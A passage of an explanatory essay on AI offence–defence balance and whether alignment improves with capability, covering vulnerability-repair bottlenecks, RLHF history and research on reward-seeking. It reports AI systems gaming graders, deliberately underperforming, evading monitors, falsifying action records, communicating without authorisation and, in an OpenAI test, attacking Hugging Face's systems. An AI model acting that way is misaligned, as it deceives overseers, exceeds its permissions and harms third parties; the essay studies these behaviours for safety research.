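| Repaired | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported 149, so the number of reported but unrepaired flaws tripled to almost 4,500. Finding twice as many flaws would have done little to make anyone safer. But the share of reported flaws that had been repaired rose from 6 to 12 per cent, and it will probably rise further as maintainers deal with recent reports.

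VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them added in two months. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. That count is probably the better measure, but it still leaves seven in eight reported flaws unrepaired.

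Checking the reports takes much of the time. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings by November and confirmed 94 per cent as real. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, Poireault writes. Each false alarm takes up time that a volunteer could have spent on a repair. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search, checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the flaws described in 80 per cent of its 120 reports.

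The shortage of people is therefore partly due to AI's limited capability. A more capable AI would raise fewer false alarms and write patches that needed less checking. When companies used an Anthropic tool on their own code, they patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. If reviewers stopped checking such patches, however, they would have to trust the AI not to slip in a new weakness, and the limit would then be alignment rather than the number of reviewers.

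### The race to install repairs

Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what was wrong with it. Greig reports that Google's researchers found attackers are getting better at this with AI. Users need to install the fix before somebody turns it into an attack.

Attackers can sometimes start before a fix is released. Krebs reports that a flaw in Microsoft's .NET Framework became public before the company released its October fix, although Microsoft had seen no attacks that used it. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview make any delay more dangerous because they reduce the time and cost of turning a flaw into an attack.

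Defenders would find it hardest to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it in software that almost everybody uses. Suppose researchers found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70 per cent of websites. AI might help PHP's developers write a fix within hours, but millions of website owners would then have to install it while attackers studied it. Some owners could restrict access to their sites until they had installed the update, but a hospital could not restrict its services as easily.

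Maintainers will also have less time to write repairs. From January 2027, Anthropic will give them 30 days instead of 90 to deal with serious flaws before it publishes the flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one model can find a flaw, another increasingly will too. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, by VulnCheck's count. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to discover an unrepaired flaw independently, but it also puts more pressure on volunteers who are already behind.

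### Institutions as a third constraint

These cases suggest adding a third quantity to the bottleneck model:

protection = min(*c*, *a*, *i*).

Here *i* is the capacity of people and institutions to act on what AI produces. If capability is 0.9, alignment is 0.8 and institutional capacity is 0.3, then protection is 0.3, and improving the AI won't increase it until institutional capacity rises. Microsoft and the volunteers behind a small open-source project may have access to similar AI, but Microsoft has far more staff to act on the findings. Funding maintainers could therefore protect people more than improving the model would.

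The constraint on software repair may be temporary. Hinton reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's security unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Anthropic expects developers to catch more flaws before releasing a program, when there are no users to protect yet. Both predictions could fail if new software brings new flaws just as quickly.

Defence against pandemics has a similar constraint. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until eleven months later. AI could have shortened the design stage by two days at most, while trials, manufacturing and delivery took far longer. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in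 their first year of use, and that they would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if every country had met the target of vaccinating a fifth of its people.

Faster institutions could not have removed all of the delay, because a body takes weeks to develop immunity and researchers must wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill less often. Trials also protect people from unsafe or ineffective vaccines. Governments can still save time by building factories and agreeing on trial procedures before an outbreak. For other diseases, capability has been the larger obstacle. Researchers spent four decades looking for an effective HIV vaccine without finding one, so faster approval would not have helped.

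### Building defences first

If a defence takes time to put in place, it helps to develop it before the danger arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called this *differential technological development* in *Existential Risks*. He doubts that people can block a useful technology for ever, but thinks they can influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, they could speed up work on vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying work on biological weapons. The weapons might still arrive, but they would do less damage.

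Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, built on this idea in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He advocates *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, preferably without giving a government or company more power over them. It covers physical infrastructure, disease, computer security and misinformation. Buterin puts more weight than Bostrom on building defences and less on delaying dangerous technologies, partly because whoever decides what to delay could abuse that power.

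Indoor air filtration clearly favours defenders. A good filter removes both natural and engineered viruses before anyone has identified them, and is of little use for making a virus. It would also prevent ordinary flu, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. An AI that designed cheaper filters would help defenders without helping attackers much.

Finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, because the same discovery can lead to a repair or a break-in. This shared knowledge makes the symmetry thesis plausible. Defenders can still benefit more if they get the ability first. Project Glasswing was an attempt to give them that head start, and it let some partners repair their software before similar models became widely available. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. But a head start helps only defenders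 who can use it, and attackers can download free models that are months behind the best ones.

Developing a defence early therefore helps only if people also put it to use, since a filter in a warehouse or an uninstalled patch protects nobody. The programme works best for defences that people can put in place in advance and that need no quick decisions in an emergency.

### Does the offence–defence balance ever change?

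Some people doubt that new technology gives attackers or defenders a lasting advantage. Computing became roughly ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet hackers neither took over the internet nor disappeared. Deaths in war as a share of the population varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had no clear long-term trend, even though armies went from swords to aircraft. This may be because attackers also have to defend. A hacker needs secure computers, and an invader has to hold the land it captures, so a technology that favours attack or defence may help both sides about equally.

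This is a fair warning against predicting sudden collapse, and the modest increase in exploited flaws in 2026 fits it. But war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. If attacking becomes easier, countries may spend more on defence or make peace, and the death rate may stay the same. Weapons have shifted this balance before. Cannon made many castles obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War. The balance can also shift for individuals without shifting for states. A terrorist who expects to die has little to defend, and one person with an automatic rifle can kill many more people than one with a sword.

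AI might help attackers first and defenders later. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and attacks through software flaws. In both cases, increased investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple formula shows how this could happen with software. Suppose each side independently has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, and defenders repair a share *f* of the flaws they find before anyone attacks. The chance that attackers find the flaw while it is still open is then

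*p*(1 − *fp*).

| Chance that each side finds the flaw | If defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% | 50% | 80% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 87% |

When defenders repair everything they find, better searching first raises the danger and then almost removes it. The danger rises at first because attackers often find flaws that defenders miss, but as searching improves further, defenders miss almost nothing. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, the danger never falls, however good searching becomes. The last column uses the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had repaired by November. This column exaggerates the present danger, since attackers ignore most flaws and many repairs are still pending. But it suggests that whether AI favours attackers or defenders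 in software may depend on how quickly people repair flaws.

### One balance or many?

Others object that there is no single balance between attack and defence. How hard it is to defend depends on who is attacking, what they want and how well each side is organised. A criminal who wants money can try thousands of companies and rob the weakest. A government that wants to disable a particular power station has to defeat that station's defences, however strong they are. The same AI tool could make the criminal's attack easier but barely affect the government's.

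Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) examines Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium-enrichment machines in Iran, and concludes that the attack very likely cost the attackers far more than it cost the defenders. Slayton argues that attackers usually succeed online because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers often have simpler goals, rather than because computer technology inherently gives attackers an advantage. An organisation could therefore improve its position against attackers without new technology, for example by installing updates sooner.

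The objection also makes defensive acceleration harder, because a defence against one enemy can help someone attack another. A country that secretly vaccinated its population against a dangerous virus would have less to fear from releasing it abroad. Even air filters could have this effect if only one country had them. Funders therefore need to ask which attack a technology would prevent and who would have access to it. If every country can make a vaccine, none can count on being the only one protected, and the vaccine reaches more of the people who need it.

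## Does alignment get better or worse as AI grows more capable?

Defenders who rely on AI will keep switching to more capable models, and they need to know whether they can trust the new models as much as the old ones. A more capable model better understands what people want from it, but it is also better at pursuing other goals and hiding that it is doing so.

### Two predictions

The hopeful prediction, that alignment improves as AI grows more capable, is based on failures caused by misunderstanding. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges. Many failures of weak systems are of this kind and disappear as the systems improve. But Christiano's assistant was already aligned, because it was trying to do what its boss wanted. A better understanding of people's intentions therefore improves alignment only if training also leads the model to act on them.

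Developers may be able to teach this with little extra training. In June 2026, OpenAI described a model whose ordinary training included a small amount of practice in beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare. The practice cases came from health, law, engineering and other fields, and tested each trait under pressure or against competing incentives. The model became more truthful and more open to correction. It also did better on dozens of separate tests, including tests of deception and *reward hacking* (scoring well in ways the developer did not intend). The model seems to have learned something general about good behaviour from a few examples, as the hopeful prediction requires, but it may also have learned something general about what tests reward.

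The gloomy prediction starts from reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose honest work earns 40 points on average, while cheating earns 100 but loses 150 if caught. If the monitor catches half of all cheating, cheating averages only 25 points, less than honest work. Once the agent can evade the monitor four times in five, cheating averages 70 points, more than honest work.

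Baum concludes that, under current methods, more training can therefore make a model less safe. A better monitor delays the problem until the agent learns to evade that one too. The agent may understand the rules well, but training leads it to treat them as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. It may learn to obey them in situations that resemble alignment training and break them elsewhere. The hopeful prediction depends on better understanding, but better understanding would also help the agent tell those situations apart.

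### Which habits spread in training

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, one of which let a model tamper with its own reward. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

Whether a bad habit then spreads depends on how common it is at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to describe this:

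d*L*/d*t* = *k·g*.

*L* is the logarithm of the odds that the model shows the habit, *g* is the habit's advantage in reward, and *k* is a constant that sets the speed of learning. If the advantage is steady, the odds multiply by the same factor in each period. A habit that starts in 1 per cent of attempts and doubles its odds each period appears in more than half of attempts after seven periods. One that starts in a millionth of attempts takes twenty periods. If the grader penalises the habit, *g* is negative and the habit dies out.

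Beam's developers fitted the constant on a single training run, then used the same approach to predict gains in reward across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. They could also predict, from measurements taken before training, whether a given misbehaviour would increase or decrease under different reward functions. The same starting model can become more or less aligned depending on what the grader rewards, which counts against any simple law that alignment rises or falls with capability.

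Training may reinforce some habits under almost any grader. For example, working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, so training on a thousand kinds reinforces it on all of them, while a trick for passing one kind of programming test is reinforced only on that kind. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show that sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about the grader dominant, even when it is very rare at first.

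Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It too predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. This is awkward for developers, because they vary training to make models more generally capable.

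### Reward-seeking in one training run

A *reward-seeker* is a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to recognise because it behaves like a helpful model whenever being helpful scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed. They used four stages of a single training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training.

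The researchers trained copies of the model from each stage on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. For a second copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. If both copies followed the grader, the model was putting the grader ahead of users. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law.

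Across 14 coding tests, later stages of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed much less between stages when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against the law, so the later stages were not just better at absorbing whatever they read. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

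They then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the job | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

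The late model was less honest than the early one when it believed dishonesty would be rewarded, but more honest when it believed honesty would be. Anyone who tested both models only in the second situation would have concluded that training had made o3 better aligned. Good results on alignment tests are therefore weak evidence of alignment when a model may recognise what the tests reward. The gap between the two situations also widened in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

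Højmark and colleagues found that training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the training. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and one failure to replicate it on another model doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it fits the Beam equation, in which the outcome depends on the starting model and the grader. The o3 result is also about reinforcement learning rather than capability itself, so a developer who made models more capable in another way might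 avoid the problem. Safety training might also have reduced the effect in the version of o3 that people used.

### Comparing successive models

Developers' own tests show that reward-seeking continued after o3. Højmark and colleagues collect examples from 2026. While testing Claude Mythos, Anthropic found that the model had once obtained the answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of the grader, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same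 set-up.

These results don't show a trend because they aren't comparable. One is a single episode, another is a share of training episodes, and METR's is a rate of detected cheating on tasks. Developers have also begun to look inside models for signs they could not have noticed before, so some of the increase in reports may come from better detection. The examples do show that newer models still have the problem.

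Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacks have also become more sophisticated and varied as models improved. A weak model with the same disposition might have failed to find the loophole. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes today's misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a drive to score well in training and evaluations. This drive is less alarming than secret long-term plans, because developers control the scores, but it gives little reason to trust a model when nobody is scoring its work.

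Baum's cat-and-mouse game may be avoidable. Hu and colleagues used a monitor to flag cheating, as usual, but did not penalise the model for it. Instead, they confined what the model learned from the flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters and removed those parameters after training. This could prevent even some cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned its task. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

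### Safer per task, more dangerous overall

Total harm can rise even if each new model is better aligned than the last. Suppose the chance of serious misbehaviour per task halves, people give the new model four times as many tasks, and each failure does five times as much harm because the model can do more. Expected harm then rises tenfold, since ½ × 4 × 5 = 10. To keep expected harm constant, the developer would have to cut the chance of misbehaviour per task to a twentieth of its previous level.

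People also get more out of the new model, so a tenfold rise in harm may still be worth accepting. The table repeats the same step three times, starting from invented figures of $1 of benefit per task and $1,000 of harm per failure:

| Generation | Chance of failure per task | Tasks | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.9 million |
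| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 4 million | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 40,000 | 16 million | $16 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 4 | 1 in 80,000 | 64 million | $64 million | $100 million | −$36 million |

Every generation is twice as safe per task as the one before. For three generations people also gain more each time, so a company could truthfully report that both safety and benefits are improving. The fourth generation does more harm than good. The harm model in the first section had the same rise and fall with alignment held fixed. Here alignment improves with every generation, but too slowly to prevent the fall.

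The calculation treats failures as independent, so it may underestimate the chance of large disasters. Thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, and if they can communicate, one agent's misbehaviour can spread to the rest.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

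The attack on Hugging Face began mostly with agents that had received unsolvable exercises, which the test's designers had included by mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never added that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

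The agents organised themselves more than their developers had planned. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own exercise. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer, much as the research on reward-seeking would predict.

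METR's account is incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the attack. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that week.

Amodei warns that a more capable swarm could be catastrophic, which could be true even if alignment got no worse. He estimates that a swarm able to hijack computers across the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also says the incident was not just one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

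The facts in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) allow a calmer reading, that the company ran a badly designed test without its normal protections and can fix both. It had asked its agents to hack something. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The usual safeguards were off, and when OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the set-up it uses for ChatGPT's customers, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. If its monitors had been running, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Some agents also read the message board and refused to join in, one of them because the activity was "clearly unethical".

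That probably explains why the attack happened in this test and not in ordinary use, but it is less reassuring about alignment. OpenAI found that cheating by probing for hidden files and testing the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose. A hundredfold reduction is large, but running a hundred times as many agents would cancel it out. And if the models behave well only with the safeguards on, people's protection comes from the safeguards rather than from the models' alignment. OpenAI itself does not take the calmer view and calls the incident a "warning shot".

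### Setting limits for an AI of unknown ability

A company could cope with models of varying trustworthiness if it could test each one and give the more trustworthy ones more freedom. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that this works well if more capable models are better aligned and fails if they are less aligned.

In the model, the right action *θ* depends on circumstances the AI can observe, and the AI chooses an action *a*. People's payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)², so they lose more the further the action is from the right one. The AI's payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², so it prefers to overshoot the right action by its bias *b*. The company knows neither the AI's bias nor its capability, so it tests the AI before deciding which actions to permit. A capable AI can pretend to be weak by underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but a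 weak AI cannot pretend to be capable.

Take an AI that buys supplies, where the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If its bias is 10, it wants to spend 10 too much each time, and the best spending cap turns out to be 90. If its bias is 30, the best cap is 70. Now suppose there are two equally common types of AI, one weaker and one stronger:

| | Bias of the weaker AI | Bias of the stronger AI | Best caps if the company knew the type | Best caps it can achieve |
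|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability | 30 | 10 | 70 and 90 | 70 and 90 |
| Bias rises with capability | 10 | 30 | 90 and 70 | About 78 for both |

If more capable AIs are less biased, the stronger AI has every reason to show what it can do, because it gets a higher cap. The company then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If more capable AIs are more biased, the stronger AI would get a higher cap by sandbagging. The company can prevent this only by ignoring the test results and giving both AIs the same cap, which is too tight for the weaker AI and too loose for the stronger one.

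Bias may also rise over some levels of capability and fall over others. The best policy then sets a single limit for systems of similar capability that would otherwise have an incentive to sandbag, and separate limits for the rest. Economists call this *ironing*, because it flattens the stretches where the ideal rule slopes the wrong way.

The model is simple and omits some ways that real evaluators can detect sandbagging. Still, it captures a harm from declining alignment that is easy to miss. Companies decide how widely to release an AI system partly by testing its capabilities, and those tests would lose their value when people most need them.

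Bergemann and colleagues also found, more hopefully, that a company can in principle use a weak and biased monitor to choose a stronger AI's rewards so that the stronger AI does exactly what people want. The monitor does not need to identify the right action, but it must detect how the stronger AI is biased, for example by reading its reasoning.

### When AI no longer needs people

Some people hope that alignment will matter less than this suggests, because AI and people will keep needing each other. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that even if AI is better at everything, its supply will be limited, which may leave well-paid work for humans. The economist Robin Hanson relies on law instead, and expects people to live on income from their property. Mohseni (2026) replies in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that such arrangements cannot replace alignment once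 AI is far more capable than people.

Biologists call a relationship *mutualism* when it leaves both partners better off than they would be alone. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and by then the AI may already be competing with people for land and energy. People could therefore accept a peaceful deal that leaves them worse off than they were before AI existed.

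In Mohseni's model, people and an AI with no concern for them divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI has made those resources four times as productive, people need a quarter of them to live as well as before, which leaves three-quarters for the AI. The AI gains from this deal only if it would lose more than a quarter of its output by going without people. If it could take all the resources and still produce 80 per cent as much without people, no deal would leave both sides better off. If AI had made resources ten times as productive, people would need only a tenth, and a deal would remain possible until the AI could produce 90 per cent as much without them.

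This condition depends on how much the AI needs human workers and institutions, not on its raw capability, because doubling its productivity doubles what it gets either way. An AI that did not need human workers or institutions at all would have no reason to trade, so people would need some other leverage over it. In the example with a quarter, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output if the talks failed. This leverage also weakens as the AI's output grows, because the same sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of that output.

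After that, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about their welfare. If its other goals are insatiable, meaning it can always use more resources, the alignment people need approaches perfection as capability grows. That need would grow even if alignment itself improved with every model, as in the table of four generations.

Mohseni's argument assumes, without proving, that AI will become independent of people. New kinds of human work might keep appearing. Smith's argument may also still hold, though he concedes that starving humans to build more AI could be profitable if people can turn energy into computing power. The writer Matthew Barnett objects that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. This addresses the fear of a hostile AI better than it addresses Mohseni's model, in which people can become poorer by losing resources to a stronger competitor,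 even one that isn't hostile. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, people would be bargaining with whoever controls it.

Alignment may also be hard to keep once developers have achieved it. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants in which those that hold on to more resources spread faster. Aligned variants give some of their resources to people, so misaligned ones displace them unless somebody reliably penalizes misalignment. Monitors, developers who retire bad models, or customers who stop using them could do this. Customers will do so only if they can tell which variant is misaligned and do not prefer it for getting more done.

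## How do alignment research and capability research help or undercut each other?

Customers sometimes prefer the better-aligned system because it gets more done. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed partly as a first step towards aligning much stronger systems. It also helped make ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. People still disagree about whether RLHF made the world safer.

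### How RLHF works

OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more writing exercises instead of a story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this behaviour in three steps:

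1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever scored well.

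The last step needs no new human judgements, so a modest number of rankings can guide a lot of training. But the model learns to score well on an imperfect approximation of human preferences, which makes reward hacking possible.

The team called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The final stage of training the largest version took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

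Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models. In the bottleneck model, alignment was the limiting factor, because GPT-3 could already write a story about a frog but people had trouble getting it to do so.

InstructGPT was aligned only in a modest sense. It followed the preferences of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. It also obeyed most harmful instructions, and when users told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a worse case of the same problem in an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading AI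 figures and named them. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it.

RLHF at first made the model worse at some reading and translation tests, a loss of performance called an alignment tax. The team removed most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. A low tax is good for safety because companies are more likely to use the method, and it also made RLHF commercially attractive.

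### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Paul Christiano, who led some of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to build the simplest method to learn how it fails, and that more ambitious methods such as debate use the same machinery. He also thought others would have developed RLHF before long, and guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Holding RLHF back, he argued, would have made AI look weaker than it was, so progress might have come later but more abruptly.

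One critic replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic argued that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which did as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought the free and convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF, and that training on good sample conversations would have worked about as well.

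Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, soon seemed to be evidence against his view. It was openly hostile to some users, and commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic considered it commercially unviable. But the commenters were guessing about one product, and Sydney could also search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it.

Christiano and his critic disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that year's total investment in AI by 2 to 5 per cent, and he estimated that its release had brought human-level AI one to four weeks closer. His critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, on the grounds that the new money would go more directly into advanced AI and the race might become self-reinforcing.

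Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by advancing capability. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano answers that developing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

Christiano has the stronger argument here. Even sixteen weeks is short compared with the years of oversight research that RLHF made possible, and these estimates cover the whole release of ChatGPT, of which RLHF was only one part. But weeks may be the wrong measure of the harm, because if ChatGPT drew in large companies that would otherwise have stayed cautious about joining the race, the damage could continue long after the extra investment had run out.

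### What alignment research gets from capability

Christiano found a different objection more compelling, that alignment researchers could have waited for others to build larger models and worked meanwhile on methods suited to small ones. Most of the methods that were supposed to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and began to work only on stronger models. He had expected debate to give interesting results with models of about 7 billion parameters, and was wrong by a factor of about 100.

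An experiment from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows how sharply a method can depend on scale. The researchers gave models a first attempt at a task and written feedback on it, then asked for a better version. When the task was to remove offensive words from a sentence, the models succeeded this often:

| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
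| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Anyone with access only to the three smaller model sizes would probably have concluded that written feedback was useless. RLHF did not compensate for small size here, although people had preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. People's preferences for a model's answers are therefore weak evidence of whether it can use a correction.

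Researchers also need models that are capable of the misbehaviour they want to study. To behave well only during tests, for example, a model must be able to tell a test from real use. Amodei likewise says early models were too weak to learn much from. More capable models can also criticise and test other models. The critic's capability matters, since in debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic that was no better than the judge at recognising right answers did not help.

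Small models are still useful for studying mechanisms, such as showing that a training method works at all or that an agent will exploit a flawed goal. Guest and colleagues mention a simple robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people grading it. This example shows that human approval can reward the appearance of success even when the system being trained has no sophisticated intelligence. Small models are also cheap enough for researchers to repeat an experiment many times, which they can rarely afford with frontier models.

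Small models are a poor guide to problems that appear or grow with scale. A safety method may fail on a small model because the method is bad or because the model is too weak to use it, and a small model that behaves well may be unable to misbehave. It makes sense to work out a method's mechanism on small models first, then check whether it holds in the strongest models available.

This dependence gives alignment researchers a reason to want stronger models, which can itself be dangerous. One commenter on Christiano's post worried that deliberately building examples of failure would also advance capability. An agent that can betray its overseers at the right moment has to plan and understand its situation, so someone trying to produce one may find better ways to build planners. Researchers can reduce this risk by studying existing models, but it grows if they have to invent new abilities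 to produce the failure.

### Can anyone tell the two apart?

Whether RLHF counts as alignment or capability depends partly on the definition of alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment". The first, *task reliability*, means that a system does what people want. The second concerns harm to society, and the third concerns AI that pursues undesirable ends and might take control from people.

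If alignment means task reliability, any answer worse than the best possible one is a failure of alignment. A program that makes a mistake in a difficult proof is then misaligned, and nearly all capability research becomes alignment research. This definition is practical because developers can measure task performance, and because a missed tumour harms the patient just as much when the program had the right goal. But it leaves no way to ask whether capability or alignment is scarcer, since a program could never have one without the other.

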